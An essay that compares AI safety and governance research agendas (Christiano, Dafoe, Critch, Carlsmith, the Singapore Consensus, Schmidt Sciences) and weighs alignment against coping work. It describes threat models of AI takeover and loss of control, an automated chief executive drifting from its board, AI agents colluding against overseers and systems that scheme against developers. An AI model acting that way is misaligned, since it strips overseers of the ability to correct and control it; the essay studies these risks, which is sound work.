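Some of these disagreements are only about words, and people could avoid them by describing the failure instead of asking whether "alignment" failed. But the words can still affect what people work on. The protest system sounds like a job for engineers if people call it an alignment failure, and like a job for courts and voters if they call it a political failure. Christiano has said that it is bad to use definitions to settle implicitly which research deserves priority, and that he wanted separate terms so that people could compare the problems openly.

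### Is any of the maps complete?

In a footnote, Dafoe allows safety and governance to serve as exhaustive categories for the work needed. This is consistent with his preface, which calls the agenda "neither parsimonious nor comprehensive", because the two categories can cover all the work without the agenda listing all of it. Laws for digital minds, for example, fall under governance because they aren't safety work, but the agenda has no heading for them.

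He tried to include every question that might be pivotal, but he describes the result as only superficially comprehensive, with single sentences standing in for large bodies of thought. He expected to update it as the field changed.

Karnofsky is the most modest about how complete his list is. After describing six issues, he guesses that he has "only scratched the surface", and he is sure there are many angles he has not thought of. He also deliberately left out problems that AI would merely bring sooner. That may be why his list omits the false alarm, since mistaken warnings of nuclear attack are older than advanced AI.

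The top row of Christiano's tree in *ai alignment landscape* comes closest to covering everything, though he did not say the tree was complete, because its "coping" box can include any harm that remains when AI is aligned and competent. All four failures fit on the tree, but three of them fall in that one box. Dafoe's questions about repression and war or Karnofsky's about digital minds would be more useful to someone who wanted to prevent them.

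The tree also doesn't define "well" in "make AI go well". People who disagree about its meaning could accept every box and still want opposite outcomes. For instance, the government in the first example might consider its protest system a good outcome.

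## If AI systems were aligned, would the other branches still need work?

Most researchers who put alignment first accept that the world could still go badly wrong even if AI systems were aligned. They disagree with their critics about how many of the remaining problems aligned AI and existing institutions would handle, and about whether work on those problems needs to start now.

### The case for putting alignment first

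Shah gave a short version of the case in December 2020, and thought his view was close to Christiano's. He began by conceding that aligning one system with one person "does not guarantee that AI goes well".

He concentrated on that problem anyway because it is unusually well defined. Someone trains a system in some environment and wants to be sure it isn't trying to hurt them. Researchers can study this years in advance without guessing what governments will do or how public attitudes to AI will change.

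Shah also expected a solution to help when many people are involved. Suppose a town wants an AI system to divide scarce water fairly among its farmers. The town needs a way to build a system that aims at what people mean by fairness, and Shah was looking for methods of that kind.

He thought governments, courts, police and antitrust authorities were better placed than technical researchers to handle the rest. He had a large comparative advantage in technical work, so he did that and was very supportive of people who worked on governance.

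Much of this is advice for someone with Shah's skills. A diplomat with no talent for mathematics could accept all four points and keep negotiating treaties. To show that alignment matters more for everyone, its advocates need the further argument that nobody will be able to share the wealth or protect digital minds if misaligned AI takes over. Karnofsky also used this argument when he ranked the issues.

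### Does the risk of a takeover make the rest irrelevant?

A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* wrote that, among the challenges the paper discusses, AI takeover "trumps all the others because it is the default outcome", and that the others mostly assume people will still be in control.

Moorhouse replied with an analogy. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the other preparations, but the couple shouldn't spend nearly the whole budget on car safety. The commenter objected that crashes are unlikely, and said a better analogy would be that one of the couple is about to join a mission to Mars that half the engineers on the guest list consider a death trap.

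The two analogies differ mainly in how likely the disaster is. Moorhouse compared a person who puts the chance of takeover at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. If all the work is equally tractable and neglected, preventing takeover is 60 times as important to the first person as to the second. Other work matters only if there is no takeover, so it is worth about 40% as much to the first person as to the second (40/99). If the first person's estimate were 90%, as the commenter's is, the figure would be about 10%.

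Such estimates can change quickly. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in January 2026 lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Extinction and takeover are not quite the same, but if the chance of takeover fell from 45% to 6.5%, preventing it would become about a seventh as important by Moorhouse's method, and other work would become 1.7 times as important.

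A very high estimate isn't necessarily a reason to prioritise technical research either. The commenter doubted that anyone could align a superintelligence and wanted an enforced global moratorium, which is a job for politicians and diplomats.

### When each system serves its own user

Even if every system were aligned with its user, the systems might cause a catastrophe together. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort the possibilities by how many people hand tasks to how many AI systems:

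- Single/single: one person and one AI system
- Single/multi: one person and several systems
- Multi/single: several people and one system
- Multi/multi: several people and several systems

A company or government can count as one person if it is organised well enough to act as one. The paper covers only threats to humanity's survival, and most technical research on these threats had focused on the single/single case.

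Critch and Krueger argue that a powerful single/single system would not stay that way for long. Outsiders would want a share of the control. Its creators might disagree over how to use it, especially if they had not really expected to succeed. They could also sell copies for profit, and other research groups would try to build the same thing. The world would soon have many powerful systems serving people with different aims.

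*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) shows formally that even if each person has perfect control of their AI system, the collective outcome can fall short of the best possible by any amount.

For example, suppose two companies each have an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants. Each system can hold back or race, with these invented payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
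|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 100 | 0 |
| **Race** | 101 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, a company gets 1 more by racing. Both systems therefore race, and each company gets 1 instead of the 100 it would have got if neither had raced. The systems still race if the 100 is replaced by any larger number *H* and the 101 by *H* + 1, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

The result shows that such traps can exist, but not how common they are. An enforceable contract would let the companies escape this trap, and aligned AI might help them write it. Another result in the same paper shows that systems with very similar preferences and perfect control can still end up far from the best outcome, so the ability to cooperate matters too.

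### Critch and Christiano

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) called contributions to alignment generally unhelpful to humanity's survival. He later explained that technology companies were already trying hard to make their systems do what the companies want, so an additional thoughtful researcher would do more good by working on how AI-enhanced companies and countries could bargain with and govern each other.

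Christiano replied with what he called a standard argument for alignment. AI systems may end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people. This would happen less often if developers had better control over what their systems try to do. He asked which step Critch rejected.

Critch answered that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant would not automatically make society healthier. A system also has to fit into society, so other people need to be able to see what it is doing and that it is fair. Otherwise they may fight over it, even if its owner is perfectly happy with it.

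*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes how this could end. In one of its stories, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. People get so many cheap goods that it is hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

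Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The ending is the same because competitive pressure remains. Aligning or closing one company would not stop the process, since another would take its place.

Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would stop benefiting them. Such a company could compete just as hard and still spend the proceeds on what its shareholders want, including food and clean air.

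Critch replied that a company's board might begin by meeting regularly to correct its automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them. The system obeys, and gradually drifts from what the board would have wanted. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

Christiano regarded a system as a paradigm case of misalignment if it keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding numbers close to 1 up to 1. If a system gets each decision right with probability 0.9999, independently of the others, its chance of getting all of a million decisions right is 0.9999<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or practically zero. This matters only if a single mistake can be disastrous or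 if mistakes accumulate without correction.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much human values would disadvantage a competitor. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average participant saves 99% of its income and one participant saves 95%. He estimated that this participant's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is only about a third, which strengthens his point that the disadvantage is small. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but feared that ruthless competitors could gain a decisive lead early on.

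Christiano has the stronger argument about the story itself. The story relies on systems that drift away from their owners' wishes, so it doesn't show that well-aligned systems would destroy humanity. But the boards tolerate the drift because of competition. Shah thought the stories would no longer be very plausible if people fixed either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate, and Critch agreed.

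Critch put at least a 10% chance on a race between two or more cultures that ends in human extinction this century, and at most about 3% on a single power taking over the world. Carl Shulman thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk. He saw competition as dangerous mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom.

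### How much could aligned AI help?

In the 2020 exchange with Critch, Christiano described two ways people might handle a world of many aligned systems. They could use the methods for aligning AI with a person to align it with an organisation, which would make existing companies and governments more capable. AI systems that represent individuals could also deal with each other in markets or democracies, and might help people draft and negotiate agreements.

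Shulman added that honest AI advisers would warn the leaders of the great powers if a race was likely to kill them. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together had an economy of more than $40 trillion, and China's was more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and bargaining would be feasible because so few would need to agree.

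This is a strong reply to the fear that everyone will cause human extinction without noticing the danger. It is a weaker reply to the fear that a government will notice the danger and take the risk anyway, which Shulman considered possible but unlikely. It also doesn't address the situation of people whose own leaders are the problem.

Help from AI may also come too late, because the AI that could solve the hardest political problems may be the same AI that creates them. If a system can design an excellent treaty on new weapons, a similar system can probably design the weapons, and governments will take much longer to ratify the treaty than a laboratory will take to build a prototype. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise conclude that people cannot always leave such challenges to future AI.

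The best reply is that AI abilities need not all arrive together. Christiano thought that making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society was one of the most important kinds of research other than alignment. If AI becomes good at negotiating two years before it becomes good at designing weapons, governments have two years to use it as a negotiator first. But somebody has to work on getting the order right, and that work belongs under the competence or coping branch.

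Aligned AI also won't necessarily work on the problems that matter most. Companies can easily collect examples of good emails and good code, and customers will pay for systems that produce them. Training a system to make society just is much harder, and so is finding a customer for it. By default, aligned systems may mostly do the tasks people give them. They could cure diseases and still leave wild animals suffering, because few of the people giving instructions care about those animals.

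People might come to care about a moral issue if they thought about it for longer. A medieval European would have found it very hard to accept homosexuality, even if careful reflection would eventually have changed their mind. An AI aligned with that person's existing values could have helped them enforce those values for centuries. If the people who control advanced AI early on can make their power last, their moral views at that time may matter a great deal, and better advice later may have little effect.

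Someone who puts alignment first can answer that an AI that understood its users well would help them reflect, as a good friend would. This is plausible for users who want that help. But a ruler who is certain of being right will not ask for it, and an AI that insisted on giving it would no longer be doing what the ruler wanted.

Karnofsky's worry about dangerous abilities spreading too widely also applies to aligned AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that people could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, "but not indefinitely".

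Small annual risks add up over time. In an invented example where each of five governments has an independent 1% chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is 0.99<sup>250</sup>, or about 8%. With two governments, it is about 37%. New forms of cooperation could lower the annual risk, and aligned AI might help invent them.

### Can existing institutions handle the rest?

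Critch and Krueger present evidence on both sides. In 1973, scientists discovered that CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. Only 14 years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol to stop CFC production. The community that governs the internet's basic protocols has also worked for decades without a formal hierarchy.

On the other side, Critch and Krueger cite the First World War, in which generals had machine guns and mustard gas but lacked tactics suited to them. They also cite the flash crash of 2010, which Dafoe described as an accident caused by programs that were too dumb. Critch and Krueger instead emphasise that the programs belonged to competing traders and interacted in ways nobody expected.

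Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that in ten years half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish, but pollution might also rise faster than anyone could control it, and people might use the upheaval to seize power. They don't predict which would happen. They argue that it is wise to study problems involving many people and many AI systems in technical detail before the world urgently needs the answers.

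The CFC case is encouraging, but 14 years may be a long time in AI. Unlike chemical companies, AI companies might also be able to use their product to outthink regulators.

Institutions may weaken just when people need them most. Countries that get most of their wealth from oil or minerals tend to have worse institutions, perhaps because their rulers don't need productive citizens. If AI does nearly all the work, every country could become like them. A universal basic income would help people who lose their jobs, but a government that no longer depends on them for taxes or labour has less reason to keep paying it. It has even less reason to pay people in other countries.

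Pensions are a partial answer to this, because governments pay them to millions of people who no longer work. But pensioners can vote, and most people expect to become pensioners one day. Whether the payments continue may therefore depend on whether elections still matter, a political question that alignment would leave open.

Critch warned that existing laws were not ready for an economy full of powerful aligned systems. Christiano agreed that people would have to improve the legal system as the demands on it grew. He called direct improvements to the relevant institutions "one of the most important things to do for making the world better". His main doubt was whether computer scientists were the right people to make them.

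Christiano and Critch both wanted more work on coping with AI's effects. Critch thought technical research on cooperation, fairness and collective choice could contribute a lot, and gave the example of blockchains, which let strangers make agreements that software enforces. Christiano expected more from studying existing institutions.

Better institutions are also hard to choose. One commenter warned Critch against welcoming every demand for accountability, because established companies often capture their regulators, which leads to rules that are lenient towards those companies and strict towards newcomers.

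### Politics as a cause of misalignment

Shah valued alignment as a problem that researchers can study without thinking about politics. This is true of finding an alignment method but less true of getting people to use it. As Dafoe argued, racing labs have less time for safety work, so politicians who slowed the race would make misalignment less likely.

The best reply is that technical research can also make a race less dangerous, and it doesn't need a rival government's consent.

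How much reliability research helps depends on how companies decide when to release a system. Critch assumed that they mostly wait until the system reaches a fixed level of reliability. In that case, better research leads to an earlier release but not a more reliable system. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

Suppose a system now scores 75 for reliability and 65 for speed (both numbers are invented), and each score rises by 5 points a year. A new method then adds 10 points to the reliability score.

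Under Critch's rule, with a reliability threshold of 80, the company would have released the system next year without the method. If the company had had the method all along, the system would have reached 80 a year ago, so the method brings the release forward by two years and leaves reliability at release at 80.

Suppose that under Christiano's rule, the company releases the system once the two scores total 150. Without the method, it would also have released the system next year, with a reliability of 80. With the method, the total reaches 150 now, so the company releases the system a year earlier and with a higher reliability of 85.

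Society has less time to prepare in both cases, but under Christiano's rule it at least gets a safer system in return. A company that cares about its reputation or legal liability probably acts more in line with Christiano's rule, while a company in a desperate race may act more in line with Critch's.

### Multiplying the chances

Invented numbers can illustrate how the branches of Christiano's tree combine. Suppose AI systems have a 0.5 chance of being aligned, and aligned systems have a 0.9 chance of being competent enough. If they are both aligned and competent enough, society has a 0.5 chance of coping with their impacts.

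| What people perfect | Calculation | Chance that AI goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.225 |
| Alignment | 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Competence | 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coping | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.45 |

Perfecting either alignment or society's ability to cope doubles the total. Other work is irrelevant if alignment fails, but alignment research also can't make AI go well if society then fails to cope.

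The choice between them therefore depends on how much progress the same effort would make on each. Suppose another $100 million would raise the chance of alignment by only 2 percentage points, because many good researchers already work on it, but would raise the chance of coping by 5 points. The total would be 0.234 if the money went to alignment and about 0.248 if it went to coping.

If coping turned out to be much harder to influence, the answer would be the opposite. Neglect is a reason to work on a problem only if newcomers can make progress on it, and people may have neglected it because nobody knows how.

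The starting chances matter too. If alignment already had a 0.9 chance of success, the total would be 0.405. Perfecting alignment would raise it only to 0.45, while perfecting coping would raise it to 0.81. This gives someone who shares Dalrymple's new optimism a reason to shift towards coping, and someone who thinks alignment is very unlikely a reason to shift towards alignment.

The best argument for alignment is that some failures are worse than others, and counting only complete success leaves this out. Suppose a good future is worth 100, a future in which society copes badly is worth 40, and a future in which alignment or competence fails is worth 0. The expected value is then 31.5. Perfect alignment would raise it to 63, compared with 45 for perfect coping.

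But if coping badly means a cruel and permanent dictatorship, it might be worth −40. The expected value then starts at 13.5. Perfect alignment raises it to 27, and perfect coping raises it to 45. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who commented on Critch's post, treated how bad that outcome would be as one of the main considerations. The less bad it would be to live under a small elite with aligned AI, the stronger the case for working on alignment first.

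### Where multiplication misleads

The multiplication is valid, since each probability is conditional on success in the earlier steps. The result is misleading when people assume they can change one probability without revising the others.

A treaty that slows a race might raise the chance of coping from 0.5 to 0.6, which alone would raise the total from 0.225 to 0.27. If the extra time also gives researchers a 0.6 chance of solving alignment, the total rises to 0.324, and the gain from the treaty is more than twice as large.

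Progress on alignment can lower the overall chance that AI goes well. If a better method raises the chance of alignment to 0.6 but leads companies to release powerful systems before society is ready, the chance that society copes might fall to 0.4. The overall chance would then be 0.216, slightly lower than before.

People can also easily count the help from aligned AI twice. The 0.5 is society's chance of coping once it has aligned and competent systems, so it already includes whatever those systems can do. Someone who arrives at 0.5 by assuming that AI will negotiate the treaties cannot then add those treaties as a further benefit of alignment.

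Kosoy also pointed out that progress on aligning AI with society might be impossible until researchers reach some milestone in aligning it with one person. Another commenter gave the example of an AI that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third. Nobody can build such a system without first knowing how to make an AI do what one person wants.

Work on the other branches has to start early because it is slow. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and an alignment method takes three years to develop, negotiations may need to start first, even if the treaty will be useless without the method.

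## What have later maps kept, added or left out?

Christiano's tree started from the whole goal of making AI go well. Most people who have drawn maps since 2023 chose a narrower goal and said what they were leaving to others, so a branch missing from one of these maps is only weak evidence that the author thinks it unimportant.

### Six maps and their goals

The broadest later map is *Advanced AI governance*, a 2023 literature review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. He wants governance to help the world "choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and get through the transition. He sorts the research into work that clarifies the problem, work on who could act and how, and policy proposals.

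Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, deliberately leaves out alignment. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for superintelligence.) The projects are for people who want to work on something other than alignment, especially if transformative AI might arrive within about ten years. Finnveden writes that most of them would be valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed.

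Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essays are about alignment itself. He wants people to get safe help from superintelligent AI, above all with the transition to a world that contains it.

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) grouped the priorities under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth heading.

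Two more agendas date from 2026. Anthropic (2026) published focus areas for the Anthropic Institute, its unit for studying AI's effects on the world. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* describes the technical research that Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, wanted to fund that year.

| Map | Goal | Place of alignment | What stands beside it | Treatment of the other branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
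| *Advanced AI governance* | Help the world choose AI's role | One of four technical topics | Who builds AI, who can govern it, policy proposals | Mostly names them and lists literature |
| Finnveden's list (Forethought) | Make transformative AI go well | Left out on purpose | Explosive growth, good reasoning, digital minds, backup plans, cooperation | Turns them into projects, some only sketched |
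| Carlsmith's essays | Safe access to superintelligent help | The goal itself | Evaluating risk, restraining AI development, a healthy society | Develops them as means to that goal |
| Singapore Consensus (Song and colleagues; Bengio and colleagues) | Trustworthy AI | Part of developing systems | Risk assessment, control, resilience | Develops technical work, names policy |
| Anthropic's agenda | Understand AI's effects and help the public respond | No heading | Jobs, security threats, AI in daily life, AI-run research | Poses questions |
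| Schmidt Sciences' agenda | A science of trustworthy AI | At the centre | Oversight of superhuman AI, interacting AI systems | Develops only technical ones |

A branch of a map can be useful even if it has only a name. When Maas lists an issue without sources, he means that he has not found much work on it, so the entry marks a gap that someone could fill. He estimates that his review captures at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions. Finnveden gives more guidance by labeling projects with the skills they need, such as machine learning, philosophy, surveys or advocacy, though many of the project descriptions are informal notes that would need more thought before anyone could start.

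### Where alignment sits now

Maas lists technical alignment after forecasts of AI's development, its general social effects and the ways it could cause a catastrophe. He gives it five short entries, on topics like which institutions do the work, which approaches look promising and how likely the problem is to get "solved by default". Governance researchers need these facts for the same reason Dafoe's city planner needs to know the strength of steel. Dafoe wrote nine pages on safety, but Maas's readers have to follow the references to learn what the technical problem is.

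Song and colleagues define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. They divide this work into three ordinary engineering steps: specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it does so. Their scheme doesn't separate intent from competence, as Christiano's does. A drug-design system that pursues the wrong goal fails to meet its specification, and so does one that misjudges a drug's effect on the liver. This suits engineers and regulators, who have to prevent both kinds of failure, even if Christiano expected mistakes of competence to become rarer as AI improves.

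Schmidt Sciences kept misalignment as a "unifying lens". Christiano had admitted that it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and Schmidt Sciences took up this problem. Its agenda defines a system's goal as whatever the system reliably steers towards, judged by its behaviour under pressure or in new conditions. That behaviour might come from planning or from a collection of crude rules. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find out which, and when it is useful to describe a system as having goals at all.

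Carlsmith's definition leaves the most for other people to do. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he counts the problem as solved once people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main abilities, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a loss of control. He defines loss of control as AI systems that act against the intentions of their users and designers becoming the dominant actors on the planet.

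A company could meet all these conditions without having cured a single disease, because Carlsmith requires only that some people could obtain the benefits if they chose to. The company might belong to a totalitarian government that uses the system to oppress its citizens. A rival's rogue AI might already be loose, and the company might have too little power to stop it. The company also might not know how to align the next, more powerful generation of AI. Carlsmith accepts all of this and writes that solving the problem is very far from "enough on its own".

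Carlsmith considered several stricter definitions. One would require methods that work for the most powerful AI anyone could build. Another would require safety even in competition with extremely reckless developers, which means an alignment tax close to zero. A third would require AI that fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. He set these aside mainly because people who had solved his narrower problem could ask a superintelligence for help with the rest. That is reasonable if they have time to ask and want the right things, but the owners in the example might not have the time or want to ask.

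Solving alignment isn't strictly necessary on this map either. People could choose not to build superintelligent agents and get many of the benefits from narrower AI, or they could give up some of the benefits to stay safe. Carlsmith calls the second result "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if they must. Either route would need something like Dafoe's institutions, since someone would have to stop the developers who wanted to go ahead.

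### A hard problem or a weak response

In a later essay in the series, Carlsmith separates the difficulty of the technical problem from society's ability to deal with it. He calls the difficulty the "problem profile", which includes facts nobody can change, such as which kinds of training tend to produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. The "competence profile" is the range of such problems that a civilisation would handle without failing. Christiano's tree also includes competence, but as a property of the AI.

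To find the overall chance of avoiding failure, one multiplies the probability of each problem profile by the chance of coping with it, and adds the results. With invented numbers and only three levels of difficulty, the sum looks like this:

| Problem | Chance that it is this hard | Chance of avoiding failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
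| Hard | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | | | **0.555** |

Carlsmith recommends looking for the most valuable improvements in the overall chance of coping with the alignment problem, instead of insisting on safety in the worst case. Suppose the problem has a 0.4 chance of being medium and a 0.3 chance of being hard. A programme that raises the chance of coping with a medium problem from 0.6 to 0.75 would add 0.06 to the overall chance, while one that doubles the chance of coping with a hard problem, from 0.1 to 0.2, would add only 0.03. Someone who prepares above all for a world in which any old iPhone could run a misaligned superintelligence might also end up favouring a very coercive world government. But Carlsmith also finds it disturbing how many alignment plans amount to dying if the problem turns out to be hard.

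Dafoe's easy, medium and hard views of safety resemble the problem profile, and his agenda is largely about the response. Carlsmith adds a short account of what a good response requires, which he illustrates with explorers in a dark cave. Toxic slime covers parts of the cave and releases poison gas when touched. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the self-control to stand still until the way is clear.

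Carlsmith's map covers safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint. Safety progress includes alignment research, but also limits on what an AI system can do and protection of the wider world against rogue AI. Risk evaluation means testing AI systems and forecasting what the next ones will do. Restraint may come from a company's own caution, from laws and agreements, or from protests and boycotts. All three draw on what Carlsmith calls "backdrop capacity", such as an educated population, trustworthy courts and an ability to settle conflicts.

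Carlsmith's map of the alignment problem includes courts and public debate, but only because they help prevent a loss of control. In Karnofsky's deployment problem, many kinds of work likewise served one purpose. Carlsmith notes that his model could in principle cover other risks that grow with AI's abilities, but he doesn't develop it that way. A civilisation could score well on all three of the model's factors and still have a thriving secret police force with obedient AI.

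The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual images made without consent and harm to psychologically vulnerable users. But it considers only the technical research that would help prevent them.

### What the newer maps added

Dafoe already feared that AI would help dictators keep power, but newer writers pay more attention to how someone might gain it. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists priorities other than AI takeover and engineered pandemics, and puts preventing autocracy first. He argues that soon after AGI arrives, human labour will be worth nothing, and those who can spend the most on computing will command the greatest cognitive abilities. Today even billionaires have to persuade clever people to work for them. According to Forethought,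 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours now ranks extreme power concentration second among the world's problems.

The technical agendas contain much less on this. Anthropic asks whether AI will make surveillance cheaper, and whether governments or companies should be able to slow an explosion in AI research. Its list has no question about people inside an AI company seizing power, though Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has discussed that danger at length. A list of open questions is weak evidence of priorities, but it is also awkward for a company to study whether its own leaders might become too powerful.

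Later maps also added the gradual loss of human influence. Companies might replace managers with AI, voters might take their opinions from it, and governments might come to depend on its advice, until people had little say over their future even though no AI had ever rebelled. Maas traces this scenario to a 2019 essay by Christiano. The tree dates from the same year but has no separate box for the scenario. By 2026, both the Singapore Consensus and the Schmidt agenda included it, influenced by a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues.

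The two agendas suggest different remedies. Bengio and colleagues want new institutions for a world full of AI agents, such as adapted market rules, systems for tracking an agent's reputation, and bodies that say which AI behaviour is acceptable. They doubt existing institutions will adapt fast enough. Schmidt Sciences asks whether developers can design AI that strengthens people's ability to act instead of replacing it, and suggests measuring how much better a person does with the AI's help. Such a tool might lose customers to one that does the whole job, so Schmidt Sciences' remedy may depend on the institutions Bengio and colleagues propose.

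Carlsmith deliberately excludes from his definition of loss of control cases where people freely hand their companies, courts and armies to AI systems that never act against their intentions, although he agrees this could be bad. He thinks writers on alignment have too often confused the problem of stopping AI from seeking power in ways nobody intended with the problem of making sure that things go well if AI has power.

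Neither Christiano's tree nor Dafoe's agenda had a heading for the welfare of AI systems, but Finnveden devotes one of his four groups of projects to it. He thinks sentient digital minds that deserve rights may plausibly exist soon. His favourite project is to spell out existing ideas for what AI companies could do in enough detail that they are easy to carry out.

Most other branches concern problems that remain after alignment succeeds, but Carlsmith worries that work on alignment might itself do harm. The methods for controlling AI include confining, monitoring, altering and deleting it, and nearly all of them raise serious moral questions if AI systems can be wronged. He writes that beneath the abstractions of his essays "you will see cages and chains". He still puts the loss of control first because it seems more urgent and harder to reverse, but admits that postponing the moral questions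 makes him uneasy.

Interest in this branch has not grown everywhere. In 2025, Song and colleagues briefly asked how institutions could adapt if society came to recognise AI systems as autonomous entities. The 2026 edition's chapter on institutions covers identifying AI agents, helping them cooperate and penalising bad behaviour, but not that question.

Finnveden also added a branch for the case in which alignment fails. People who cannot align their AI systems might still influence the systems' traits, for instance by finding features of an AI's personality that are easy to change. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance of an aligned future worth 100 and a 50% chance of a misaligned one worth 0. If a backup plan makes the misaligned future worth 4, the expected value rises from 50 to 52, as much as if research had raised the chance of alignment to 52%. Nobody knows whether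 such traits would survive in a system that people no longer control. Christiano's tree has no place for this work because it covers what success requires.

The remaining additions respond to changes that have already happened. In 2021, Karnofsky assumed that future AI would automate research. Bengio and colleagues report that developers now use AI throughout their organisations, including to check the safety of other AI, which makes it harder for the companies to understand how well their oversight works. They want to measure how research effort is divided between people and machines, and whether automated safety work keeps up with automated work on capabilities. Anthropic asks how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion that would test the leaders of AI companies, their boards and governments.

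### What faded or fell out of scope

War between great powers was one of Dafoe's four catastrophes. Maas still covers it, including the danger that military AI leads to nuclear escalation, but it is less prominent in the 2026 agendas. Anthropic cites the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow and asks what geopolitical infrastructure a crisis involving AI would require. This might link companies with governments or with each other. Bengio and colleagues say that an adversarial race is in no country's interest, and look for research that rivals can safely share, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information. The paper's contributors include people from American and Chinese universities and companies, so they probably had good reason not to ask which country threatens which.

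The technical agendas have no section on Dafoe's questions about what humanity should want, but work such as Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* still addresses them. In it, MacAskill proposes research on the rights of AI systems, the governance of space and better collective decisions. He also lists giving AI good values as its own task, in addition to keeping AI under control. This brings back work that Christiano had partly excluded from alignment.

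The most important omission from the Singapore Consensus is policy, which both editions explicitly exclude from their scope. Song and colleagues call technical solutions "necessary" but "not sufficient" for the safety of AI. They count testing and monitoring as technical solutions, along with alignment, so it follows that alignment alone is not sufficient.

The 2026 edition supports this. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had known for years how to mitigate the kinds of harm seen in some prominent AI incidents of the past year, but that market incentives had been too weak to prevent them. They consider the science on AI-generated sexual images, including images of children, comparatively mature, and see the main obstacles in shared standards, adoption and how easily users can remove safeguards. In Christiano's terms, research has already reduced much of the alignment tax, but some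 companies still don't pay the rest. Some of these harms may therefore be easiest to prevent in the branch that the two editions exclude. Bengio and colleagues come close to saying so when they conclude that technical solutions alone "will be far from sufficient".

### Do technical and governance maps overlap more than before?

Christiano put everything society does about AI's effects in one box and didn't divide it further, and Dafoe summarised safety for people who would not work on it. Technical researchers have since given governance somewhat more attention. The 2025 Singapore Consensus has a single paragraph on societal resilience, while the 2026 version makes it one of four chapters.

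That comparison exaggerates the change, because the new chapter also took over the monitoring of AI across society, which the 2025 edition had classed as part of control. Together, the two subjects grew from about three of 24 pages in 2025 to about six of 34 in 2026, or from an eighth to just over a sixth. But some of the material is new, including the passage on gradual disempowerment. The 2026 contributors included Alan Chan of GovAI, the centre that Dafoe directed when he wrote his agenda.

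Schmidt Sciences has moved in the same direction from a narrower starting point. Its agenda has a section on risks that arise when AI systems interact, even if each system appears aligned. Critch and Krueger had the same concern in 2020. One question the funder asks is when AI agents learn to collude against the people who oversee them.

There is less sign of governance researchers moving toward technical alignment. Maas's five entries on alignment cover less of the technical problem than Dafoe's section did, perhaps because by 2023 newcomers could find good introductions elsewhere. Finnveden includes projects for people with machine-learning skills, but he excludes work whose main purpose is to align or control AI.

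Governments also work on overlapping subjects, but the division of labour remains. The British trade association techUK (2025) summarised the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute under three headings: priority risks, evaluations, and alignment and control. Although the institute is part of a government that can pass laws, its agenda is to tackle technical challenges.

The maps now share more subjects but still divide the work by method. For international agreements, for example, Bengio and colleagues want hardware that would let a country prove it is keeping a promise about AI without revealing its technical secrets. Their scope includes designing the hardware, but not drafting the treaty or persuading governments to sign it. Maas lists such treaties among his policy proposals, and he includes work on how useful AI is for monitoring arms control in the factual background that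 governance researchers need.

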